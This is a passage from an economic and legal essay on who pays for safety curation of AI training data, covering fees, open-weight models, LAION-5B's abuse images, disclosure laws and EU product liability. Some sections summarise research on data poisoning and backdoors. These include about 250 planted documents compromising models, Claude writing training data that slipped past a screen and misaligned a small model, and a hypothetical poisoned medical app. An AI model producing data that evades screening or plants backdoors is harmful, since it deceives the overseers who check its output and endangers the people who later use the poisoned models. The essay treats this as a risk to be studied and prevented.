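The form of the fee also affects how many examples the developer collects. A per-token fee raises a fine-tuner's cost on every sale and loses it business to competitors, so the fee hurts the fine-tuner more than it benefits the developer. With moderately similar products, the developer would collect about 4.1 examples under per-token fees instead of 6.25.

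Customers also differ in size, and Tsoy could solve this case neatly only at the extremes. If every fine-tuner still adds data, a large one gives a developer that charges subscription fees no more reason to invest than a small one does, because both save the same amount for each example they no longer need. If none of them adds data, those with the most to lose from accidents give the developer more reason to invest.

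### When less upstream work means less safety

A developer with enough customers will do all the safety work itself. With the numbers above and the target held at 6, this takes 24 fine-tuners. Beyond that point, fine-tuners no longer make up for what the developer leaves out. With 40 fine-tuners and β = 1, the developer's choice produces a safety level of 7.1, while a joint decision that valued accidents as the fine-tuners do would produce 9.0. The products are safer than they were with ten fine-tuners, but the developer's underinvestment now makes them less safe than they could be.

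The same can happen with only a few customers if they cannot do the work themselves. Tsoy assumes that fine-tuners can always replace missing upstream data with their own. This is reasonable for teaching a model to refuse requests or avoid toxic replies, but not for pretraining filters, which a fine-tuner cannot apply and can replace only with weaker safeguards.

If the fine-tuners have no substitute, the accident formula applies no matter how few of them there are. With β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a bargaining share of one half then reduces the developer's data by 37% and the products' safety by 21%, compared with a developer that gets the full benefit. The hold-up problem is therefore more dangerous for pretraining curation than for the later safety training that Tsoy mainly considers.

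### Why competing fine-tuners may spend more than the industry would choose

The fine-tuners' own target may be too high from the industry's point of view. A travel agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can cut its prices and take customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains little when they switch agencies. Its competitors reason the same way, so much of the advantage each pays for cancels out.

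The effect can be large. Tsoy measures product similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten fine-tuners, a similarity of 0.5 and β = 1, each fine-tuner aims for a safety level of 6, but combined profits would be highest at about 3.6. The developer would do all the work to reach that level, at a total cost of less than 12.

Customers would lose from such an arrangement because they benefit from the lower prices that safer products allow. Tsoy's measure of market welfare includes that benefit, and by that measure the best level is 5.8, very close to what the fine-tuners choose.

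That measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. If data can prevent all of that harm, and the harm is as large as the avoidable accident cost that the companies bear, the best target rises to 7.9. The adjustment can also lower the best target, because safer products cost less and sell more, and higher sales increase any harm that data cannot prevent.

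The fine-tuners' target of 6 may be too high or too low, depending on whose losses count. The developer collects 6.25 examples, which is too few by all of these standards. The best number would be about 12.6 for combined profits and 25 for market welfare.

### The two-thirds threshold and the developer's own products

In the earlier example of a defect in the training data, prevention costs 40 and saves ten fine-tuners a total of 60 in repairs. The developer can either prevent the defect entirely or not at all. If it has to pay first and bargain afterwards, it will prevent the defect unprompted only if it can capture more than two thirds of the 60. With a bargaining share of 0.5, it would collect 30 and lose 10.

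If the companies negotiated before the work began, they could divide the net gain of 20 instead. With an equal split, each fine-tuner would pay a fee of 5, and the developer would recover its 40 and gain another 10. But the fine-tuners would have to commit to paying for work that did not yet exist and trust the developer to do it.

A developer that sells its own products on the same model needs to recover less from its customers, since it keeps everything it saves on those products. In the example, with a bargaining share of 0.5, the developer would have to save just over 10 on its own repairs for prevention to pay, which is less than two fine-tuners save.

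The largest developers have much more at stake than that. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI in 2023. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, and about a third of ChatGPT's users had a paid plan. OpenAI therefore has a lot of its own revenue to protect by cleaning its data.

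This is a good reason to doubt that the biggest developers neglect every kind of data curation, but it applies only to hazards that affect their own products. A developer can also protect a chatbot with post-training and a filter on its answers, which don't help a fine-tuner that starts from the raw base model. If the fine-tuner is a competitor, the developer may prefer to keep its best safety work for itself. Vipra and Korinek raise the broader concern that developers will favour their own products over those of companies that depend on their models.

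### Reputation and rival developers

Tsoy's main model assumes that only the fine-tuners suffer when something goes wrong, but a developer's reputation can suffer too. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) cites Alphabet, which lost more than $100 billion in market value around the time critics were questioning its technical readiness in AI. The timing does not prove that the criticism caused the loss, and the criticism was about competence more than safety. Still, even a small chance of a loss that size would justify a lot of filtering.

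The harder question is whether the public would blame the developer for a fine-tuner's accident. *RealHarm* (2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of language-model applications and found damage to the deployer's reputation in almost 90% of them. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and the deployer often had to take the system offline. The examples include chatbots run by the delivery company DPD and by a Chevrolet dealership. Failures that reach the news are especially likely to bring bad publicity, so the 90% figure can't be generalized to all accidents. Some of the deployers, including Google and Microsoft, had also built the underlying model. When the deployer is a separate company, the developer is affected mainly if the deployer leaves or demands a lower fee.

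A fine-tuner that can switch developers has some leverage. Tsoy argues that rival developers would reduce fees without changing how much safety data each developer collects, because a developer would still get the same share of any value it added. The argument depends on there being some cost of switching, because otherwise developers would undercut each other until none of them earned anything from serving customers.

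The argument also treats the number of customers per developer as fixed. If two developers divided the ten fine-tuners evenly, the savings formula would give each developer about 1.6 examples instead of 6.25. Total spending would rise from 40.25 to 48.6, because each developer's data would serve only five companies.

Vipra and Korinek think competition could either harm or improve safety, because rivalry tempts developers to cut corners but a dominant company may feel little pressure to take precautions. They also report an estimate that OpenAI's price for GPT-4 in early 2024 was close to the cost of running it. Although the estimate is old, it illustrates how a price near running cost leaves almost nothing to pay for work done before release, including work on the training data.

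### Open-weight models

A developer that offers its model as a free download has no fee to bargain over. In Tsoy's terms, its bargaining share is zero, so it collects no extra safety data. Ten fine-tuners with a target of 6 then spend a total of 50.

Such a developer must have other reasons for releasing the model, and its interest in safety depends on what they are. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its model. A more open model is cheaper to fine-tune and attracts more use, but it also helps a future competitor. The fine-tuner also learns how the model behaves, which makes staying with it cheaper.

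Xu and colleagues found that the developer is most open when this learning effect is either weak or very strong. If it is weak, the developer charges a high fee and takes its profits before the competitor arrives. If it is very strong, the developer charges a low fee and relies on experience to keep the fine-tuner from switching. In between, the developer restricts openness so that the competitor learns less.

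Their model does not include safety, but a developer's wish for wider use could encourage or discourage data curation. A base model that needs less repair is cheaper to fine-tune and should attract more users. However, adding good examples, as Tice and colleagues did, can lower test scores, which should make the model less attractive. Some open-weight developers also earn money from their models indirectly, as Moonshot AI apparently did through its commercial partnership with Cursor.

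Developers of open-weight models are the least likely to be paid for filtering, and they also have the fewest alternatives to it. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot monitor requests or cut off a customer, and the post-training safeguards are easy to remove.

### Harm to people outside the deal

A fee can reflect only the losses that a fine-tuner expects to bear. A company that makes a coding assistant gains nothing from its base model being unable to help someone make a pathogen, so it would not pay extra for that safety, however much the public might value it. In Tsoy's formulas, *b* would be close to zero for that hazard, and the developer would collect no extra data even if it had all the bargaining power. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer as safety data grows, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

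*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how often harm to others becomes a cost to the company responsible. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents involving such companies, the team checked whether the company mentioned that type of risk in its filings, before or after the incident. Companies did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, and for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to independent news media.

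A company may have borne a cost that it did not disclose. One incident may be too small to interest Alphabet's investors, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the gap in disclosure between system failures and social harms also appeared within individual companies. Alphabet had already disclosed the relevant risk in 66% of its system failures and in none of its incidents of social harm.

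Some harms to others have become more important to investors. Before 2024, the filings left out 85% of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed social groups. Since then they have left out 3%. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot say whether new laws or the arrival of ChatGPT caused the change. Developers now seem to regard toxic and discriminatory output as a business risk, which gives them a reason to curate training data to reduce it. They lack that reason for disinformation.

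### Whether customers pay for safety

All of this theory assumes that a safer model is worth more to the buyer, and the evidence for that is weak. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on pretrained models and surveyed another 86. Most were well aware of how AI can fail, but their precautions when choosing a model were often inadequate. Developers who hardly check a model's safety before choosing it are unlikely to pay extra for a safer one.

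Prices are at least consistent with buyers paying for safety. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested models that can operate software tools and grouped them by price. The most expensive group, six models costing more than $2.28 per million tokens, had the lowest median rate of harmful behaviour. But expensive models tend to be better in other ways too, and *Lumen-bench* warns that price does not measure how much a developer invested in making its model behave well.

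The nearest evidence for consumers concerns privacy. Zou asked users to choose between imaginary subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company handled their conversations. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading the conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the company from training on them. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, more than any other feature.

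Actual behaviour was less encouraging. More than 80% of the users worried about what happened to their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but only 7% of all users had Claude as their main assistant.

A developer could test whether fine-tuners will pay more for safety curation by selling two versions of a base model, one with it and one without, at different prices. The test would work only if fine-tuners could tell which version they were getting.

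## What buyers can learn about a model's training data

A fine-tuner has no reason to pay more for a curated base model if it cannot tell that model from an uncurated one. Tsoy's model omits this difficulty by assuming, in effect, that fine-tuners know how much safety data the developer has collected. In practice, a developer that has cleaned its data may struggle to prove it.

### Used cars and base models

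The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad and worth $4,000. Owners know which kind they have but buyers don't, so buyers offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners who value their good cars at $8,000 keep them, and once only bad cars are left, buyers have no reason to offer more than $4,000. Even though nobody has lied, sales that would have benefited both sides never happen.

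The seller of a base model also decides its quality. In the example with ten fine-tuners, a developer could spend 40 to prevent a defect that would cost each fine-tuner 6 to repair. Suppose the fine-tuners think half the models on the market are free of the defect but cannot tell which. Each would then pay up to 3 extra for any model, so a developer would collect at most 30 from its ten customers whether or not it spent the 40. Fine-tuners who understand this will expect nobody to do the work and will pay nothing extra. A larger bargaining share would not help, because the extra payment does not depend on what the developer did.

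*Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025) describes an industry in which AI companies reward scale and speed over careful curation. One expert interviewed for the study said, "No one cares about the data." The largest developers do filter their data, so the remark is too strong, but it is roughly what one would expect if customers could not tell how carefully the data had been curated.

Akerlof's argument also needs a seller who knows more than the buyer. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) argues that when developers buy data, the buyer knows more, because a developer can run training experiments to measure how useful a dataset is, while the owner has only a rough idea. The developer would then know more than the other party both when it buys data and when it sells the model. But those experiments measure what the data adds to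 a model's abilities, and would not reveal an illegal image or a planted document. The developer may know little more about those than its customers do.

### The LAION-5B dataset

The best-documented hidden defect in training data was in LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion image links with captions. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, assembled it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Stability AI, the London company behind the Stable Diffusion image generator, funded the work.

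In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list contained links to child sexual abuse material. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, he found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. As Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains, the researchers mainly compared the images' hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images, and did not view the material themselves.

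Thiel thought the images probably had some influence on the models, but that a model could also produce abusive pictures by combining what it had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A case study by the child-safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), cites both causes to explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 was an unusually high risk, so removing every illegal image would have eliminated only one of them.

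Buyers had trouble finding out which models the defect affected. In *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, an Associated Press report, O'Brien and Hadero (2023) named Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen. Google had decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit of its LAION data turned up pornography and racist slurs. OpenAI said it did not use LAION data. Midjourney, which also makes image generators, did not answer a request for comment, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. O'Brien and Hadero add that many other generators derived from LAION's data in some way, but it was not always clear which.

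Each organisation in the chain could say that another was responsible. Common Crawl's director told the Associated Press that LAION should have filtered what it took. LAION had filtered for illegal content, and its leaders had discussed the risk in public chats as early as 2021. But it offered the dataset for research and advised against using it in industry. Stability AI said that it filtered the versions it hosted and that it had not released the older version that caused the most concern.

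LAION (2024) describes the eight-month clean-up. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied a combined 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images, which it already had from earlier research on data poisoning. It found and removed 2,236 matching links, many of them probably dead.

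LAION then removed far more than the links that matched known abuse images, because those matches showed that its original filters were unreliable. One revised version of the dataset omits about 65 million images (1.1% of the original) that both an automatic score and a keyword filter marked as suspicious. That is about 29,000 images for every matched link. A stricter version omits about 176 million (3%) to remove most of the sexual content.

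In its account of this work, LAION names no funder and gives no cost. It credits as partners the two child-protection organisations, the Stanford group, and Human Rights Watch, which reported links to private information about children. It credits no company that had trained a model on the data. Those companies could still use the result, since anyone with an old copy of the list can delete the entries missing from the new one.

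None of this fixed the models already in use. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had partnered with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. But people had already copied the model to their own computers.

Thiel could investigate LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. A company that keeps its training data secret avoids that kind of scrutiny, so the developers most open about their data are also the most likely to suffer for its faults.

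### Illegal material in training data since 2025

Amazon's experience in 2025 raises the same difficulty. The US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material received more than a million AI-related reports that year, up from 67,000 in 2024. The "vast majority" came from Amazon, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explains that Amazon's reports concerned known abuse images, not AI-generated ones.

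The clearinghouse told Bloomberg that Amazon reports far more child sexual abuse material than the other large developers that scan their data, and NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material in Its* repeats this. A clearinghouse official quoted by The Star called Amazon's volume "an outlier" and asked where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had in place.

The number is hard for a customer to interpret. Amazon may have gathered dirtier data than its rivals, scanned more of it, or counted weaker matches. Its deliberately loose threshold probably explains at least part of the gap. A fine-tuner that treated the count as a measure of quality might avoid the company that had searched most thoroughly. The count also includes material that Amazon removed before training, so it does not measure what remained in the data used to train the models.

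### What inspection can miss

Even with complete access to the data, a buyer could not be sure of its quality. Hash lists identify only images that someone has already catalogued, and no such catalogue exists for planted text. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model at every size they tested. The pretraining data that O'Brien and colleagues filtered contained roughly 400 million documents. If 250 of those were poisoned, an inspector who read a million documents at random would still miss all of them slightly more than half the time. In a larger dataset, the poisoned documents would be harder to find, but an attacker would not need many more of them.

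Automatic screening covers every document, but a determined attacker can write harmful data that passes it. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic described a stress test of this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told the company's model Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against the screen. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still misaligned the model, mostly by using fiction and role-play. An outside attacker might not be able to practise against the screen, which is a big advantage, so the test is better evidence that such an attack is possible than that it is likely.

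Checking batches of data separately can also fail. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) describes experiments on small models in which poisoned data had little effect alone, but adding clean data that contrasted with it could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. The experiments concerned fine-tuning data. If a developer's data and a customer's data can combine in the same way, a fine-tuner could bring out a fault in a base model that had passed every test before the sale.

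A developer can truthfully describe what it looked for and removed from the training data, but it cannot certify that the rest is harmless. A buyer can reasonably ask only for measurements of how the model behaves and evidence of the developer's effort.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 the year before to about 41. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

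Twenty of the indicators concern data, and three of those cover the methods the developer used to process it, their purpose and how the developer carried them out. None covers how much material a filter removed or missed. The index gives points for disclosure, so a company could earn all three points by clearly describing a poor filter.

The scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers. Perhaps business customers ask more questions, though Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

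Developers can publish a model's weights without disclosing much about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30. Most new adaptations on Hugging Face start from Meta's or Alibaba's models, so most people who adapt open-weight models evidently do not insist on knowing much about how the developer built them.

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary covers the main data sources and includes a general description of how the developer removed illegal content. A common form makes suppliers easier to compare. But the description of removed content need not cover scientific papers that could help someone make a weapon, since most of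 them are legal, and it gives no figures to compare.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code now lists twelve subjects that a developer's published summary of its training data must cover, including the sources of its datasets and whether they contain personal information. Only one subject concerns curation, and it requires the developer to state whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. None specifically mentions illegal or dangerous content. The law also appears to reach companies that materially modify someone else's model, as Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) warns, so some fine-tuners may have to publish their own summaries.

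The early summaries would not help anyone choose a supplier. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. The company writes that it processes data to improve performance and accuracy and takes steps to reduce personal information. The summary does not mention filtering for safety, and a reader could not use it to compare OpenAI's models with each other or with a rival's.

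In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says Anthropic's summary may be the best of its kind but is still too vague to be useful. The summary gives the size of the datasets as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already used 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Johnston also criticises the disclosure law because it requires the dates when a developer first used its data but doesn't cover abuse images, information about biological weapons or the steps taken to filter them out.

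xAI, which makes the Grok models, has challenged AB 2013 in court as compelled speech and a taking of trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and developers must comply in the meantime.

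xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is a plausible reason to keep sources secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the figures a fine-tuner most needs, because a developer could publish how many documents its filter removed, and what share of a labelled test set the filter caught, without naming any source.

### Audits and tests

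An outside auditor could produce such figures without making the data public. It would run the same hash lists and classifiers over each developer's final training data and report the results. The chip time is affordable. Filtering about 550 billion tokens cost O'Brien and colleagues between $5,000 and $11,500, so the same work on 15 trillion would cost roughly $135,000 to $310,000. Getting access to the data is harder, and the auditor would also need proof that the developer had trained on the data it inspected.

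If two suppliers accepted the same audit, a fine-tuner could compare them on known hazards. But fewer flagged documents would not always mean a better model. A strict filter also discards ordinary biology text, and some fine-tuners may prefer a base model trained on some toxic text.

Behavioural testing is the only one of these methods that fine-tuners can already use to compare suppliers without their cooperation, at least if both models are open-weight. The fine-tuner would train each model on the same sample of its own data and measure the attack success rate before and after. Shang and colleagues' comparison of SafeLM with an ordinary model came very close to this test. Their result would tell a fine-tuner which model was likely to need less repair work, though not how much of the difference came from the training data. For small models, the computing costs only tens of dollars.

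Hosted models are harder to compare because the fine-tuner needs the developer's permission to train them, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning to customers. Developers can train their models to do well on published tests, so a fine-tuner learns more from private questions based on its own product. A test is also unlikely to uncover a backdoor unless it includes the cue that triggers it. And fine-tuners have little reason to test for harms to other people, such as help with biological weapons.

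## Moving the cost by liability for harm

Liability law can make a company in the supply chain pay for harm to outsiders. A fine-tuner that would not otherwise pay to prevent such harm might do so if it had to compensate the victims. When lawmakers choose which company pays, they also decide which has the most reason to prevent the harm. Whether this leads to cleaner training data depends on how the law divides the loss and whether the companies can pass it back through their fees.

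### Who should take care

Economists who study accident law look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the loss on the least-cost avoider, whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In the example with ten fine-tuners, each expects to lose $8 million from a shared defect and can repair its own copy for $6 million. The developer is the least-cost avoider because it can prevent the defect for $40 million, while ten repairs would cost $60 million. With only six fine-tuners, the repairs would cost $36 million, making the fine-tuners the cheaper avoiders. The answer also depends on the type of hazard. Only the developer can filter the pretraining data, but the maker of a health app is better placed to know that a missing allergy in a summary could kill a patient.

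Often several parties should take care at once. The economist Steven Shavell compared two liability rules in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), which set out much of the theory. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the court considers reasonable. When several companies share a loss under strict liability, each has too little reason to prevent it because each bears only part of it. A negligence rule avoids this problem because each company can escape the loss entirely by meeting the standard. But the court has to decide how much curation is reasonable and find out whether the developer did it, and outsiders can rarely do either with confidence. Strict liability instead leaves the developer to weigh the cost of filtering against the harm.

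Shavell also analysed firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the expected loss of 8 is a 10% chance of losing 80, and the fine-tuner has assets of only 50. It can lose at most 50, so its expected loss is 5 and it will not spend 6 on a repair. A large developer can pay more, but one defect could cause all ten accidents together. If there is a 10% chance of a combined loss of 800, a developer with less than 400 to lose will not spend 40 on prevention.

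Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if everyone affected can bargain freely and at no cost, they will agree on the cheapest arrangement wherever the law places the loss. Liability would then determine only who pays to prevent the defect. A liable developer would prevent it at its own expense, while liable fine-tuners would jointly pay the developer to do so. In practice, ten fine-tuners may struggle to agree on a joint payment, and the strangers whom an app might harm usually have no dealings with the developer.

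### Dividing the loss among eleven firms

Suppose the fee is fixed and the law makes the developer strictly liable for a share *s* of every loss. Each fine-tuner bears the rest, 8(1 − *s*), and repairs its copy if that exceeds 6, which happens when *s* is below 25%. If the fine-tuners do not repair, the developer expects to lose 80*s*, so it spends 40 on prevention when *s* is above 50%.

| Developer's share | Example | Developer's loss if nobody acts | Each fine-tuner's loss if nobody acts | What happens | Total cost |
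|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10% | 8 | 7.2 | Each fine-tuner repairs | 60 |
| 25% to 50% | 40% | 32 | 4.8 | Nobody acts | 80 |
| Above 50% | 60% | 48 | 3.2 | The developer prevents the defect | 40 |

Moving a moderate part of the loss to the developer is worse than leaving it all with the fine-tuners. If the developer bears 40%, it would rather lose 32 than spend 40, and each fine-tuner would rather lose 4.8 than spend 6, so neither would spend the money. Above 50%, the developer's exact share doesn't change the outcome, so lawmakers would only have to put most of the loss on the developer, without measuring responsibility precisely.

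The gap in the middle exists because prevention at 4 per customer and repair at 6 together cost more than the loss of 8. With twenty fine-tuners, prevention would cost only 2 per customer. The developer would then start preventing the defect once its share of liability reached 25%, the same point at which the fine-tuners would stop repairing it, and the gap would disappear. Divided liability is therefore riskiest for models with few commercial users.

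The same problem can arise with harm to the public. In the earlier variation, each fine-tuner bore 3 of the loss of 8 and the public bore 5, so nobody acted. If the law makes the fine-tuners compensate the public, each faces the full 8 and makes the repair. If the law makes the developer compensate the public instead, the developer would owe 50, so it spends 40 to prevent the harm. But if the law splits the public's loss equally between the developer and the fine-tuners, each fine-tuner faces 5.5 and the developer faces 25, so the victims are compensated but again nobody prevents the harm.

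### When fees cancel the shift

These results depend on a fixed fee. Suppose the developer negotiates with each fine-tuner after doing its safety work, and they split the gain equally. The model is worth 20 to the fine-tuner before any cost from the defect. If the fine-tuner is liable, it makes the repair for 6, which leaves a gain of 14, and it pays the developer a fee of 7. If the developer is liable for everything, the two companies still prefer a repair costing 6 to a loss of 8. Their contract can require the fine-tuner to make the repair and keep the fee at 7, or the developer can pay for the repair and charge 13. Each company ends up with 7 under either liability rule.

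If the developer prevented the defect, it would earn an extra 10 from each customer. As before, the total of 30 is less than the 40 the work would cost, so the developer will not do it, whoever is liable.

In an appendix, Tsoy reaches the same conclusion for per-token fees, assuming each pair of companies bargains over the fee and the fine-tuner's own safety data together. Moving part of an existing liability from the fine-tuners to the developer changes neither their safety spending nor their profits, because the developer charges more.

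New liability, for harm that no company previously paid for, does have an effect. Tsoy adds two amounts to the developer's cost per unit sold: *b*ₚ, which safety data can reduce, and *a*ₚ, which it cannot. The companies' incentive to make the product safe is then proportional to

(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ),

where *w* is the cost of running the model, and 1 is the most any customer would pay for a unit. The second factor rises because each accident now costs the companies more. The first falls because the product earns less and they sell fewer units. Take the earlier case in which β is 1 and each fine-tuner aims for a safety level of 6. Liability that doubles the avoidable cost and adds nothing else raises the target to about 8.5. Liability that raises the avoidable cost by only a quarter, but reduces the first factor by 30%, lowers the target to 5.6.

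A higher target does not necessarily lead the developer to do more work. In Tsoy's formulas, while the fine-tuners are still adding data of their own, the developer's choice depends on how much money its examples save them, not on what accidents cost, so the fine-tuners would supply the whole increase. The result is better for pretraining filters, which fine-tuners cannot replace. With transferability of 0.5, doubling the avoidable accident cost would lead the developer to do 59% more safety work and make the products 26% safer.

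All of these bargains depend on fine-tuners knowing how much safety work the developer has done. If they cannot tell a curated model from an uncurated one, the fee cannot depend on the difference, and a liable developer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a defect. The thresholds for a fixed fee then apply again. Shavell similarly argued that a seller's liability matters more when consumers misjudge the risks of what they buy. Secrecy around training data weakens the incentive from price, so it strengthens the case for developer liability. The developer could still undo the effect of liability with a contract, such as an indemnity, that shifts the loss back to the fine-tuner.

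### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The most important new liability law for this purpose is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a May 2026 correction. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

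The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, treats software as a product. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, state that this includes software used over the internet and give AI systems as an example of software, but they exclude mere information. A base model built into an app seems to fit the directive's definition of a component, which can be intangible. A dataset such as LAION-5B is probably just information, so the organisation that compiled a faulty dataset would face less risk of liability than the developer that trained a model on it.

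The company that makes the finished product is liable for its defects, including those in components it chose to integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

Fine-tuning is not always a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the change must create a hazard, increase one or change the nature of an existing one. It must also alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. Because developers release base models for others to adapt, they can hardly call ordinary fine-tuning unforeseen. A company that trained the refusals out of a model would fit the definition better. Either way, a fine-tuner that sells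 an app under its own name is the app's manufacturer.

Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. For example, someone who replaced a car's brakes could show that the work did not affect a faulty airbag. This defence works badly for a neural network, because fine-tuning can alter every parameter.

A developer may face more liability for hosting a model than for offering it for download. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer performs it or consents to it. A developer that fine-tunes the model on its own machines for a customer performs the modification, so it cannot easily argue that a resulting defect arose after the product left its control. A developer whose customer downloaded the weights can argue this more easily, although courts might treat a licence that expressly allows modification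 as consent.

Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the others under national law. No contract can reduce what the victim receives. If the product was defective, the developer's liability is also not reduced because a third party contributed to the damage, such as an attacker who poisoned its data.

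The directive's one restriction on reimbursement is that a manufacturer cannot recover from a small or very small supplier of software built into its product if the manufacturer waived that right in their contract. Under the EU's definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. The leading base-model developers are far too big to qualify, but a start-up selling a specialised model could use such a waiver to leave the entire loss with a larger fine-tuner.

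Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects and the original developer is not. So *s* is zero for an open model from a university. The directive still covers products that companies give away in the course of business. Its recitals state that putting open-source software in a public repository does not count as supplying it, unless the developer does so as part of a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether this exception applies to Alibaba, which gives away its Qwen models and sells cloud services on which customers can run them. A developer whose licence forbids certain uses might also fail to qualify for the exemption, since the recitals describe open-source software as free for anyone to run, change and share.

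Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal files. Purely economic losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. These limits exclude much of the harm that better data could prevent, including most toxic output and the exposure of private information. They also prevent a fine-tuner from using the directive to recover the cost of repairing a defective base model.

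### A poisoned document in a medical app

A hypothetical case shows how a claim might work. Someone plants documents in a base model's pretraining data, which makes the model leave out drug allergies whenever the prompt names a certain clinic. A company fine-tunes the model for an app that summarises doctors' visits. A doctor relies on one of the summaries, and the patient has a severe reaction to a drug.

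The patient can sue the app's maker and the base-model developer together. Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order both companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the European Union's recitals, this can include documents that a company must create by compiling information it already has. For instance, a developer might have to search its training data for the clinic's name and report the results. If a company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes its product was defective.

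In a claim against the app's maker, the patient only has to show that the app was defective and caused the injury, wherever in the supply chain the fault began. A claim against the base model's developer is harder, because the patient must also show that the model was defective and made the app defective. But under the directive, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the patient would not have to explain how the model works.

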